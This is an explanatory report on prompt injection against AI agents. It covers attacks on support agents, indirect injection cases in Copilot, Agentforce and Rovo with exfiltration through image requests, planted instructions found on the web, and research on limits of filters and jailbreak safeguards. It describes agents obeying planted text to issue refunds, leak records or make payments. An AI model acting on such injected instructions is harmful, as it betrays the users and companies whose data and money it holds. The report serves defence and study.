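Other agents asked for a one-time code before changing an account, but in one case a faulty limit on wrong guesses allowed extra attempts. A company's automated phone line may also require weaker proof of identity than its chat agent. Some phone lines accept the caller's number as proof, which callers can fake. Others ask for personal details, and in one case the researchers took over an account by guessing the last four digits of a Social Security number. Improving the chat agent's check does little to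 protect an account if the phone line still gives access to it with weaker proof.

Attackers can also get around human approval. In one example, the attacker's email included an invented earlier exchange with the support team. The console that staff used to follow the conversation showed this exchange as a genuine approval from a colleague, and the agent went on to refund $4,200.

The rewards are good evidence that companies accepted at least some of these findings as real. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire do not name the companies or say how many agents resisted the attacks, so the research gives no failure rate. Many of the faults were in the software that identified the user to the agent. Even a model that resisted every manipulation would have disclosed the data, because its records identified the attacker as the customer.

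### Disclosure and action

| Case | System | What outsiders could reach | Rule that existed only as written instructions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Live service | Instagram accounts without two-factor authentication | None known; Meta blames a faulty check in code | Action, with possible disclosure |
| Zenity | Replica with test data | A knowledge file and Salesforce records | Who should receive the agent's emails | Disclosure |
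| Tenable | Test agent with invented data | Other customers' reservations and card details; the price field | Not to reveal other customers' records or give trips away | Both |
| Quarkslab | Client's pre-production system | Internal procedures, tool data, classifier results | Not to answer questions about itself | Disclosure |
| Intigriti | Agents at unnamed companies | Customers' accounts and data | Varied; some identity checks existed but failed | Both |

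The written rules failed in different ways. In Zenity's test, the attacker's text overrode the agent's instructions. Quarkslab's target kept obeying its rule and refusing questions about itself, but the rule did not cover the requests that worked. A better-trained model might have helped the agent Zenity tested. It would have done little for Quarkslab's client, whose rule was too narrow, and nothing for the Instagram users who lost their accounts through a request that looked legitimate.

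A company can reverse some effects of these attacks, but it cannot take back information an intruder has already read. Meta could cancel reset links and return accounts to their owners, and a travel company that notices a price of $0 can correct it before the trip. But the stolen Instagram accounts gave access to private messages, dates of birth and linked services, and Meta told Nebraska that it did not know what personal information, if any, the intruders had looked at.

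Disclosure is also harder to notice than a changed record. Affected Instagram users lost access to their accounts, and some saw strangers' images on their pages, yet Meta still took 44 days to discover the abuse. If Zenity's replica had been a real company's agent, its customers would have noticed nothing, and the only sign would have been an email in the agent's outbox.

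## How can an outsider steer an agent they never speak to?

Zenity's researchers could email the customer-service agent directly because its job was to answer outsiders. Many companies give agents only to their own staff, with no public chat window or inbox. An outsider can still steer such an agent by putting text where the agent will read it.

Suppose the parcel company's office staff have an agent that reads complaints, looks up orders and sends emails. A stranger fills in the complaint form on the company's website and includes an instruction meant for the agent. The form saves the complaint to a database, where it has no effect. Three days later an employee asks the agent to summarise the week's complaints. The agent fetches them all, and the stranger's text enters the model's input along with the employee's request. If the model follows the stranger's instruction, the agent acts with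 the access that the company granted for the employee's work, so it can open orders that the stranger could not.

Up to that point, the employee has only asked a reasonable question, and the stranger has never logged in to anything. The stranger has less control than someone typing in a chat window, who can read a refusal and try again. The stranger usually can't see the agent's reply or choose when an employee will ask a question, and may never learn whether the agent read the planted text.

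Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, notes that an attack may work without any direct input from the user. An agent that sorts mail on arrival could be attacked this way. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also points out that text planted on a single web page can influence every AI system that reads the page.

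### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate with the outside world.

The complaints agent has all three, because it can open orders, read what strangers write and send emails. Removing any one would prevent this kind of theft. An agent with no private data has nothing worth stealing, one that reads only trusted text never receives the thief's instruction, and one that cannot communicate externally cannot send the thief what it finds.

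The ability to send data out is the easiest of the three to overlook. Willison warns that an agent can do this through any web request, including one that loads an image, or through a link that the user clicks. The web address can contain the data, and the server at that address can record every request it receives. A chat window that displays images from the internet can therefore leak a customer record even if the agent has no email tool.

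The three capabilities may also come from separate tools, each of which looks safe when an operator reviews it alone. Willison worries that MCP encourages people to combine tools from different sources. In one case, GitHub's own MCP server provided all three by itself. It could read public issue reports that anyone may file, open private code repositories, and propose code changes that exposed what it had read.

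Willison lists 14 earlier cases of the same weakness between April 2023 and February 2025, in products that include ChatGPT, Google Bard, Amazon Q and Slack. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which stolen data could leave. Four later cases show how well that approach works.

### An email and a web form

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, chats and files. In January 2025 the security company Aim Security found a flaw, which it called EchoLeak, that let an outsider extract data from Copilot by sending an employee one email. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* that the attacker needed no account and no access to Copilot. When the employee later asked a question about work, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents and follow the email's instructions. The attacker could reach any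 message or file that the employee could open through Copilot.

Copilot's answer included an image, and the request to load it sent out the stolen text. The employee's software made that request automatically, so Aim called the attack "zero-click", although the employee did have to use Copilot.

Microsoft had several safeguards against this attack, and all of them failed. A classifier that screened incoming text did not flag the email as an attack. A filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers missed links written in one format. The browser blocked images from unapproved websites, but one of Microsoft's Teams services was on the approved list and would forward requests to any address.

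Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim published its findings on June 11. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said nobody had exploited it in the wild.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production AI system, and write that people had largely considered such attacks theoretical. Willison (2025) described it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. The list of earlier cases supports Willison's description. EchoLeak also had no victim to set it apart from those cases, since it was a demonstration by researchers.

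A similar flaw appeared that summer in Agentforce, a platform for building agents that work with companies' Salesforce customer records. Many of these companies have a website form where prospective customers, or *leads*, can leave their details. Noma Security, which named the flaw ForcedLeak, showed that a stranger could put instructions in the form's description field. When an employee later asked the agent about that lead, it also followed the stranger's instructions and looked up other leads. The data at risk included email addresses, information about pending sales and historical records, according to SC Media's *New Salesforce AI agent vulnerability enables data compromise*.

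The data again left in a request for an image. Salesforce allowed images only from approved websites, but its list still contained a domain whose registration had lapsed. Noma's researchers registered the domain and received the lead data on their own server, as Willison (2025) describes. The Hacker News (2025) reported that such a domain could cost as little as $5.

Noma informed Salesforce on July 28, 2025. By September 8, Salesforce had recovered the domain and begun blocking its agents from sending output to addresses outside a trusted list, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. In its alert, Salesforce described this control as protection "after a successful prompt injection", acknowledging that a model may still follow planted instructions.

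The Hacker News names no victim. Salesforce advised customers to search their existing leads for suspicious entries. This search can find an attempted attack, but a planted entry does not show whether any data was leaked.

### A link and an uploaded file

In June 2026 Varonis, the company that found the Dialogflow flaw, disclosed another weakness, this one in Microsoft 365 Copilot's search feature for businesses. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes how the attacker sent an employee a link to a genuine Microsoft address that included text for Copilot's search box. After one click, Copilot treated the text as a request from the employee and carried it out.

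Copilot could then search the employee's mailbox, calendar and shared files. Emails often contain login codes and password reset links, so an attacker could have taken over other accounts too. The data again left through an image, which the employee's browser requested while Copilot was still writing, before the filter on finished answers took effect. The request went to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which was on the approved list, and Bing's servers then fetched the attacker's address.

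In SearchLeak, the attacker's words arrived where the employee's own request would normally go, not in a planted document or email that Copilot read, so the attack does not quite fit the definition of indirect prompt injection. Training a model to distrust retrieved documents would therefore not cover this request. The trifecta still describes the attack, since the link was untrusted content.

The Next Web reports that Microsoft listed the flaw in the public vulnerability catalogue on June 4 and rated it critical. ThreatCluster, an automated news summary that cites BleepingComputer and Microsoft, says that Microsoft fixed it on its servers in early June and that there was no sign of real attacks.

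Varonis had earlier found the same entry point in the consumer version of Copilot, and Taler was surprised that it also worked in the business version. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) records a later vulnerability found by Varonis, which affected both versions until Microsoft patched it in August. It also used a specially written link to extract users' data.

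The remaining case concerns Rovo, an agent that works across Atlassian's software products, including Jira, where teams track tasks, and Confluence, where they keep documents. In PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, a user uploads a file containing hidden instructions and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Following those instructions, Rovo also sends the contents of tickets and documents to the attacker's website without asking for approval. PromptArmor, which assesses the security of AI products for companies, says the instructions could also come from a support ticket or a connected service. Any other data that Rovo could open through its connectors was at risk too.

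Rovo has a tool for opening web pages, and nothing stopped it from opening an address that the agent had just composed from private data. Switching off web search for the whole organisation removed only the search and left this tool in place, although a customer might reasonably have expected the setting to stop the agent from opening such addresses.

PromptArmor reported the flaw to Atlassian on May 23, 2026. Atlassian thanked PromptArmor and gave it a case number. After more than two months and several reminders, PromptArmor had heard nothing further, and it published its findings while Rovo was still vulnerable. The published findings describe a demonstration and name no victim.

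### Why the way out is hard to close

| Case | Entry point | Data within reach | Way out | Fix | Known victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email to an employee | The employee's emails and files | Image request through Microsoft Teams | May 2025, on Microsoft's servers | None; Microsoft reported no exploitation |
| ForcedLeak | Public web form | Sales leads and related records | Image request to a lapsed but approved domain | By September 8, 2025; domain recovered, destinations restricted | None named |
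| SearchLeak | Link that an employee clicks | The employee's mail, calendar and files | Image request through Bing | June 2026, on Microsoft's servers | None reported |
| Rovo | Uploaded file, ticket or connected service | Jira, Confluence and connector data | Tool that opens web pages | None when PromptArmor published | None named |

In three of the cases the vendor had already limited where images could come from, and the data left through an address on the approved list. A single approved service that forwards requests will defeat such a list, and so will an approved domain that someone forgets to renew. Taler advises companies to look for approved services that fetch whatever address they are given.

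Rovo's web search setting was misleading in a different way. An administrator who had turned it off and then checked Rovo against the trifecta might have counted only two of the three capabilities and concluded that the data was safe. Avoiding that mistake required knowing which tools the setting removed.

Closing one route also leaves the other two capabilities intact. Copilot is useful because it can read incoming mail and private files together. Reddy and Gujral say that Microsoft reportedly added an option to keep outside messages out of some of Copilot's work, and they acknowledge that this makes it less useful because it may ignore relevant information. If an operator doesn't accept that tradeoff, each newly discovered way to send data out exposes the same data again. The two Copilot flaws of 2026 fit this pattern. Gavish writes of Google's own products that indirect prompt injection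 is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on."

### Damage when nothing leaves

The trifecta is a test for data theft, and an agent can pass it and still do serious harm. Suppose the parcel company takes away the complaints agent's email tool, blocks images and links in its answers, and lets it update orders. A planted complaint can no longer make the agent send a customer's address to a stranger, but it could still make the agent redirect a parcel, issue a refund or delete other people's complaints. This kind of damage requires only that the agent reads untrusted content and can change something.

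Some of the instructions that Unit 42 found on real web pages had aims of this sort, including destroying data and making unauthorised payments. An attacker may also want only a favourable decision. Unit 42 describes a page selling supposedly military glasses at a fake discount, with hidden text intended to make an AI system approve the page as an advertisement. If the system had followed the hidden text, it would have moved no private data and changed no record except its own decision. David C's example of an instruction hidden in a CV works the same way.

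An agent can also leak data through its permission to write. If the complaints agent can edit the status notes that customers see on a public tracking page, people outside the company can read anything it copies into those notes. An operator who looked only for email and web tools would miss this.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a paper that Willison quotes, proposes a stricter rule. Once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be "impossible for that input to trigger any consequential actions". This covers both theft and unauthorised changes, but it considerably limits what the agent can do. The complaints agent could not issue a refund in response to a complaint, although that is when a refund is most likely to be due. Engineers have several designs for easing this limit, mostly by separating the part of a system that reads strangers' text from the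 part that acts.

### What people have planted on the open web

The four cases came from security companies looking for flaws. To find out what other people were doing, Google searched for planted instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive whose monthly snapshots each contain two to three billion web pages, and published the results in April 2026. Its researchers searched for typical phrases, used Google's Gemini model to assess whether each passage was out of place on its page, and then checked the results by hand. Many of the initial matches were articles about prompt injection. Unit 42's article shows why these are a problem for such searches, since it contains many real examples and opens with a notice telling AI agents not to follow them.

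Most of the genuine instructions were fairly harmless. Some site owners wanted to change an assistant's tone as a joke, or to add context to its summaries. Others wanted assistants to recommend their business or to leave the site alone. A small number of instructions were meant to steal data, and several sites had text telling an agent to delete all the files on its user's computer. Google thought the deletion attempt it examined was unlikely to work. It found few signs of the advanced methods researchers published in 2025, and most of the malicious examples seemed to be experiments or pranks by individual site owners.

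Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and found that the malicious category grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. But Google does not give the number of pages, so the increase could still be very small in absolute terms. The figure also measures only attempts, so it is unclear how many agents obeyed.

Google acknowledges that its search would miss unusual wording and that the archive leaves out most social media. The bigger gap for companies is that an archive of public web pages does not normally include emails, support tickets or submitted forms, which are the channels through which outsiders reach internal agents. Attacks on those agents could therefore have risen or fallen without affecting Google's figure.

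Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Forcepoint, a security company, also found a similar mixture of harmless and malicious planted instructions. Unit 42 goes further and says that attackers are now actively using the technique. It has good evidence of attempts, including 22 ways of constructing or hiding the instructions, but less evidence about their results. Unit 42 rates severity by what the attacker intended because it has little information about which methods succeed, so a "critical" rating can apply to an instruction that no agent ever followed. It knew of no confirmed case in which an attack like the one on the glasses page had fooled an ad-checking system in actual use.

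### Criminal use and confirmed losses

By the summer of 2026, there was clearer evidence that criminals were trying to make money this way. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns found by the security company Zscaler. In one, a page posing as the documentation for a programming library told AI coding agents that they needed a $3 licence key to fix an error, and directed the payment to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. The same site also tried to cheat human programmers. In the other, a copy of a cryptocurrency service's website contained hidden text telling agents to treat it as the real one. In both campaigns, the attackers also manipulated search results to make agents more likely to find the pages.

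Zscaler tested its own agent on the sites with 26 models, and the agent made the fraudulent payment with 4 of them. These payments took place in Zscaler's test environment, and Mascellino does not report any real customers losing money.

Criminals have also begun selling tools for this. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes advertisements on closed forums for programs that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with planted instructions, priced from about $150 a month. These advertisements fill part of the gap in Google's data, because most of the products target mailboxes and calendars. Calendar invitations are particularly convenient for attackers because they can appear in the recipient's calendar before the recipient accepts them.

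An advertisement is weaker evidence than an attack because it shows only that someone hopes to find buyers. Proofpoint, an email-security company, calls the methods experimental and doubts whether an agent would process the text in one of the PDF files as the seller intended. It adds that most reports of prompt injection still come from research.

Google, Zscaler and Proofpoint document attempts or preparations, but none identifies a company that lost data or money to a planted instruction. One possible reason is that serious attacks have been rare. Proofpoint suggests that criminals have little incentive to change methods while deceiving people still works well. The crude instructions that Google found are consistent with this, although Google found them in the channel that is easiest to observe.

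The other possibility is that some victims have not noticed. In the EchoLeak demonstration, Copilot's answer did not mention the attacker's email, and the employee would have seen at most a broken image. A Rovo user who reopened the chat later would have found ordinary suggestions for their tickets. With SearchLeak, Bing's servers, rather than the employee's computer, sent the request that reached the attacker. Microsoft runs the systems involved and can look for past attacks more easily than any customer can, so its statement about EchoLeak deserves some trust. However, the statement covers only that flaw.

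Fraudulent payments are easier to detect than copied data because they appear in the victim's accounts. If planted instructions start to cause regular losses, companies may be able to confirm thefts of money well before thefts of records.

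## Why can a model not simply be taught to ignore hostile instructions?

EchoLeak, ForcedLeak and the Rovo attack all worked because a model followed instructions in text that it should have treated only as data. Developers train models to ignore instructions in emails, web forms and documents, which makes attacks harder but cannot guarantee that they will fail. A trained model still sometimes treats data as instructions, and an attacker needs to find only one input that makes it do so.

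### One stream of tokens

Before a model processes text, software splits it into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. In a standard model, the word "refund" gets the same numbers whether the parcel company wrote it in the system prompt or a stranger wrote it in a complaint. The numbers then pass through many layers, and in each layer a mechanism called *attention* mixes information from different positions in the text. The model's next word or tool call therefore depends on the stranger's words as well as the company's.

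The markers that separate the system prompt from the complaint are also tokens, and the model has to learn their meaning from examples. They make the model more likely to treat the complaint as data, but they don't guarantee that it will.

A model also can't use grammar to tell which text is a command. A programming language has fixed rules about what counts as a command, but in English, "send it to the new address" could be an order to the reader, a customer's request or a quotation from last week's email. The model has to work out which from the situation, as a human reader does.

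Training also pushes models toward obedience, since people want assistants that do what they are told. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues point out in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (2024) that the instructions a chatbot should follow can occur anywhere in its input. An agent is useful because it can carry out requests that no programmer foresaw, but the same ability lets it carry out a planted request.

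### Why SQL injection had a cure

In SQL injection, too, a computer treats a stranger's text as a command. On the parcel company's website, the stranger might type that text into a search box for order numbers.

The fix is a *parameterised query*. The programmer first gives the database the command with a gap where the order number belongs. The database works out the command's structure before it receives the visitor's text, which it can use only as a value to fill the gap. If the visitor types SQL, the database looks for an order with that text as its number and finds none. This works for any text, so nobody has to recognise an attack.

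*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) finds the same pattern in two other old flaws. In a buffer overflow, an attacker's data spills into the part of memory that controls a program. In cross-site scripting, a web page runs code that a visitor submitted as text. In both cases, engineers had more success restricting where code could run than spotting malicious input.

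A language model has no equivalent of the database's first step. An operator can write a prompt with a gap for the complaint, but the model does not fix the prompt's meaning before the complaint arrives. It reads both together, so the complaint can change how it interprets the rest. In the statement that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published on December 8, 2025, David C writes that inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'", concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be, and warns against products that claim to stop such attacks.

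SQL injection was slow to disappear even though a fix existed. David C dates the flaw to the 1990s and the peak in attacks to around 2010, and says safer defaults became normal only after a decade of break-ins. Companies are now adding language models to most kinds of software, and David C fears a similar wave of breaches, this time without a complete fix.

A standard model does not enforce a boundary between instructions and data, but it can learn to treat them differently. Researchers have measured how well models do this.

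### Measuring the boundary

Zverev and colleagues built a test of 9,160 cases. In one, the model has to say whether a text about a product launch is positive or negative, and the text ends with an unrelated question about what a group of crows is called. A model that treats the text purely as data will only judge its tone, so if the word "murder" appears in the reply, the model has answered the question.

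The researchers put each question among the instructions in one run and in the data in another. The *separation score* is the share of questions the model did not answer in the data, out of those it answered among the instructions. A perfect model would score 100 per cent, and a model that treated both positions alike would score close to zero. A second score, for usefulness, is the share of all questions that the model answered when they were among the instructions.

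None of the nine models did well without help, with separation scores ranging from 13.3 to 73.2 per cent. Larger or newer models in the same family tended to do worse. Zverev and colleagues suggest that this is because stronger models are better at doing two tasks at once, so they do both.

The researchers then tried several remedies, including better-worded prompts and *fine-tuning* (further training on examples of the desired behaviour). The table shows the results for five of the models as percentages.

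| Model | Separation, untreated | Separation, best prompt | Separation, fine-tuned | Usefulness, untreated | Usefulness, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8 | 95.3 | Not tested | 83.3 | Not tested |
| Gemma-2B | 73.2 | 92.4 | 95.0 | 36.7 | 30.1 |
| Phi-3 | 13.3 | 30.8 | 97.0 | 84.8 | 69.2 |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 30.8 | 49.8 | 98.4 | 86.0 | 51.6 |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 44.3 | 62.6 | 93.3 | 83.3 | 16.5 |

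Fine-tuning produced high separation between instructions and data in all seven models that received it, but six of the seven also became worse at following real instructions. Llama-2 had answered 83.3 per cent of the questions it was supposed to answer, and after fine-tuning it answered only 16.5 per cent. GPT-4 improved greatly with a better prompt and lost no usefulness. But Zverev and colleagues had used GPT-4 to write much of the test, which may have given it an advantage. Even with the better prompt, it still answered hundreds of questions it should not have answered.

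These models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The test also used the user's message as the data, although developers train models to obey users, so the scores without a remedy look worse than they should. On the other hand, the stray questions were harmless, and nobody had designed them to get past a defence. The test still shows that a model can confuse data with instructions when nobody is attacking it, and that the remedies of the time left many errors or, in most cases, made the model less useful.

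### Can any model be perfect?

In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) argue that training can never make the boundary between instructions and data perfect. They define a property under which a model's refusals and tool calls may depend on what an outsider's text means, but not on how the outsider spells or encodes it. They set out to prove that a model cannot guarantee this property if it processes trusted and untrusted text together, has no built-in barrier between them, and decides on tool calls within the same calculation.

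Part of the proof gives the lowest possible error rate for telling, from the numbers inside the model, who wrote a piece of text. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, that rate is ½(1 − TV). TV is the *total variation distance*, which measures how much two distributions differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they do not overlap. At a TV of 0.98, the best possible detector would be wrong 1 per cent of the time. Another part relies on training covering a finite number of wordings, while people can write the same thing in endlessly many ways.

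The theorem is weaker than it sounds. For single words the overlap is obvious, because the company and the stranger both use "the". In the later layers, where each word's numbers also reflect its context, Pant and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that the two distributions overlap. The property is also very strict. A model that refused a request slightly more often when it contained a spelling mistake would violate it, even though this would not help an attacker. Pant and colleagues say that the result does not make all defences equally ineffective. They also exclude systems that process trusted and untrusted text separately, or that leave decisions about tools to software outside the model.

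### What a filter can guarantee

An operator can also filter the model's inputs or outputs without changing the model. Several groups have looked for mathematical limits on what such filters can do.

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) start from Rice's theorem, which says that no general method can correctly determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property. A filter that judges what code would do therefore cannot be right about every program. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory and does not strictly apply to real ones. Still, the long struggle to detect computer viruses suggests that the problem is hard in practice too.

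Their other argument applies to any filter that checks one exchange at a time. Someone who wants a forbidden answer can split the request into parts that are each harmless, then combine the answers. The filter can classify every part correctly and still fail to keep the forbidden answer from them. In the same way, a filter that checked each of the parcel company's replies for a complete customer record would miss a record given out in pieces over several replies.

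This argument assumes that the person knows how to divide the request and reassemble the answers. Glukhov and colleagues note that this may require already knowing most of the forbidden answer. For example, any written secret can be split into harmless letters, but the letters are useless to someone who doesn't know their order. The result does not show that people can extract every secret this way, and the risk depends on the case. They also did not examine filters that read a model's internal calculations. They conclude that the problem belongs to computer security, where access controls are a standard response, and that better language models will not solve it.

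*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) examines filters that are weaker than the model they protect. Filters are normally weaker because one as large as the model would add delay and cost. The proof uses *time-lock puzzles*, which cryptographically seal a message so that anyone can open it, but only after a set amount of computing. A model with enough time can open a sealed instruction and follow it, but a much faster filter can neither open it nor distinguish the prompt that contains it from a harmless one.

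The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist, as most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.
- The filter runs much faster than the model and cannot inspect the model's internal workings.
- Innocent users write sufficiently varied prompts, so the filter cannot simply approve a short list.

The theorem shows that, under these conditions, at least one model exists that no such filter can protect. The researchers built that model for the proof and concede that its behaviour may be contrived, but they argue that a filter whose designers cannot see inside the model has to work for every model, so one counterexample refutes a general guarantee. That is a fair answer to anyone who promises a perfect filter, but it does not show that a particular company's model and filter have such a weakness, or that an attacker could find it.

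*Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) goes further than the theorem by saying that the results should hold for any filter-based system. The published version of the work, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), also draws the strong conclusion that spending on safety must match or exceed spending on capability. The theorem about prompts rules out a guarantee from much weaker filters, but it does not establish how much money is enough or that an equally powerful filter would work.

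Ball and colleagues prove a similar limit for filters that check a model's answers, even if the filter is more powerful than the model. The limit applies only when recognising the harm takes more computing than the filter can do. They accept that filtering is easy when the harm is easy to recognise. This exception is important for companies, because ordinary software can recognise a payment card number in a reply.

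*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves that a defence that rewrites prompts before the model sees them cannot make every output safe if it leaves safe prompts unchanged and turns similar prompts into similar rewrites. Many real filters fall outside this result because they can block one prompt and pass another that is almost identical. NIST, the US standards agency, reports another proof, modelled on the work of the logician Kurt Gödel, that no fixed set of guardrails is robust against every adaptive prompt. NIST takes this as a reason to keep monitoring and updating defences after release.

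### An agent has to act on some of what it reads

Suppose the parcel company's agent could always tell which text was data. A customer writes that they have moved and would like a parcel sent to their new home. If the agent never acts on a request in a customer's message, an employee has to make the change, and the company gains little from the agent. If the company instructs the agent to carry out such requests, the message again determines what the agent does.

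The agent then has to determine whether this person is allowed to redirect this parcel. As with Meta's password resets, it cannot do that from the wording of the request, so a separate check has to establish who is asking.

Wang and colleagues call such jobs context-dependent tasks. For example, a coding agent may need to follow a project's configuration file, and an office agent may need to act differently depending on whether a document is approved. Wang and colleagues found that existing tests mostly leave out these tasks. This favours defences that discard or ignore what the agent reads, because they stop attacks and are not penalised for the useful work they also prevent. When the researchers tested eight defences on a set of tasks that included context-dependent ones, none was trustworthy, useful and fast at once. Some refused so readily that the agent was unusable for complex work.

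A filter that blocks anything unusual has the same drawback, because real customers misspell words, switch languages and paste in long chains of old emails. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this tradeoff for harmful requests that are split into harmless parts. A defence that guarantees a limit on how much forbidden information a person can piece together must also withhold some useful information from honest users. How much it must withhold depends on how much the forbidden and useful information overlap. For a company that overlap can be considerable, since the order details a thief wants are also what the customer is asking for.

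### Is a guarantee necessary?

Companies rely on many imperfect protections, and training and filters can be useful as one layer among several. Some of these defences stop most attacks that attackers have not adapted to them. Narisetty and colleagues think that security must come from outside the model, but they reject the claim that training and filters always fail.

Companies let people answer email even though people can be deceived too. OpenAI makes this comparison in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 22, 2025), which is about the agent in its web browser. It says that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". In the next sentence, OpenAI expresses optimism that a fast cycle of finding and fixing attacks can keep reducing the real risk, although others often quote the first statement as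 an admission of defeat.

That cycle uses a second AI model, which OpenAI trained to attack the browser agent. The attacking model can try an injection in a simulator, see how the agent responds and revise the injection. In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacking model planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead. OpenAI then trained the agent against the attacks found this way and released the improved version. The announcement gives no attack success rates from before or after this training, so it shows that the method finds serious flaws but not how many remain.

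OpenAI wants people to use its browser, so its admission that the problem will persist is more credible than its optimism. The optimism is still reasonable, because a defender who finds an attack first can train the model against it.

The comparison with people supports caution as much as confidence. Companies limit how much a clerk can refund without a second signature because they don't expect the clerk to spot every fraud. Copies of the same model also share the same weaknesses, whereas clerks may differ in which tricks fool them. An attacker can often practise on one copy before approaching a company that uses another.

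The critics' best evidence is that the boundary between instructions and data inside a model can be improved. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) applies a fixed rotation to the embedding of every data token, so the same word is represented by different numbers as data and as an instruction. This separates the two kinds of text from the model's first layer. The company's software determines which text is data, and a stranger cannot change that by imitating a marker.

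Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this change in design raised separation scores by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points, with little loss of usefulness in most models. It also lowered the average success rate of planted instructions from 14.7 to 4.9 per cent on one standard set of attacks, and from 45.6 to 28.1 per cent on another. The models had not been trained to resist attacks, so these reductions came from the design.

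ASIDE therefore weakens the claim that models inherently cannot represent the difference between instructions and data, but it does not show that they will always ignore instructions that appear in data. The remaining attack success rates are far from zero, the models were small, and the attacks came from fixed benchmarks that were not adapted to the new design. The operator must also know in advance which text is data. This suits an assistant that summarises emails, but is harder for a public chat window, where a customer's message is both a request to fulfil and text from a stranger.

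Ordinary training has improved too. An interviewee in *A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack* says that leading models are now much harder to manipulate through prompt injection, but that this may not be enough for highly sensitive uses. Tests of current models can measure the improvement, but they can't establish whether it is enough, because that depends on how often an attacker can try and how much harm one success would do. If an agent obeyed one planted instruction in a thousand, and each attempt were independent, an attacker would need about 700 attempts for an even chance of success. A program filling in a complaint form could make that many attempts far more easily than a person writing letters.

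A failure rate that is acceptable for an agent that only summarises public reviews might be unacceptable for one that can open every customer's order. David C concludes that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

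## How well do safeguards against jailbreaking hold up?

Training alone leaves gaps, so developers put further safeguards around their models and pay people to attack them. Most published tests concern requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, where developers have invested the most effort. These tests show what a well-funded defence can achieve, but they are less informative about how well safeguards would hold up for an agent that guards customer records.

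### The layers

In *refusal training*, the developer trains the model to turn down forbidden requests. *Classifiers* are separate models that screen the user's messages and the model's answers. In *account monitoring*, the developer looks for users who keep setting off the classifiers, investigates them and may ban them. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models, adds that some developers also look for attacks already spreading online and defend against them.

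Adding a classifier helps only if it catches attacks that the model misses, which it won't do if both have the same weaknesses.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed results for one such system, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a plain-English list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. Anthropic's shorter account for the public, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model then wrote many sample requests and answers for each category. The researchers had these translated, reworded and rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks, and trained two classifiers on them, adding harmless text to limit false alarms.

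The input classifier checks the user's message. The output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and estimates, after every token, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the software stops the answer mid-sentence. To cover a new danger, the researchers can edit the list and retrain the classifiers.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and 183 actively took part. They had two months to find a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that works across a whole class of forbidden requests. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for one that got detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent about 4,700 hours on the task, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400.

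No participant got all ten answers, even at half the detail an unguarded model would give, but some did extract harmful information. The researchers traced one report that appeared to be a complete success to a bug in the surrounding software, which had let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged the output.

The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic built a lighter version and tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks. With refusal training alone, the model blocked 14 per cent of them. Adding the classifiers raised that to more than 95 per cent.

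The lighter version needed 23.7 per cent more computing than an unguarded model and refused an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary users' conversations. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, that increase was too small to distinguish from chance. If real, it would mean 3,800 more refusals per million conversations.

### The public challenge

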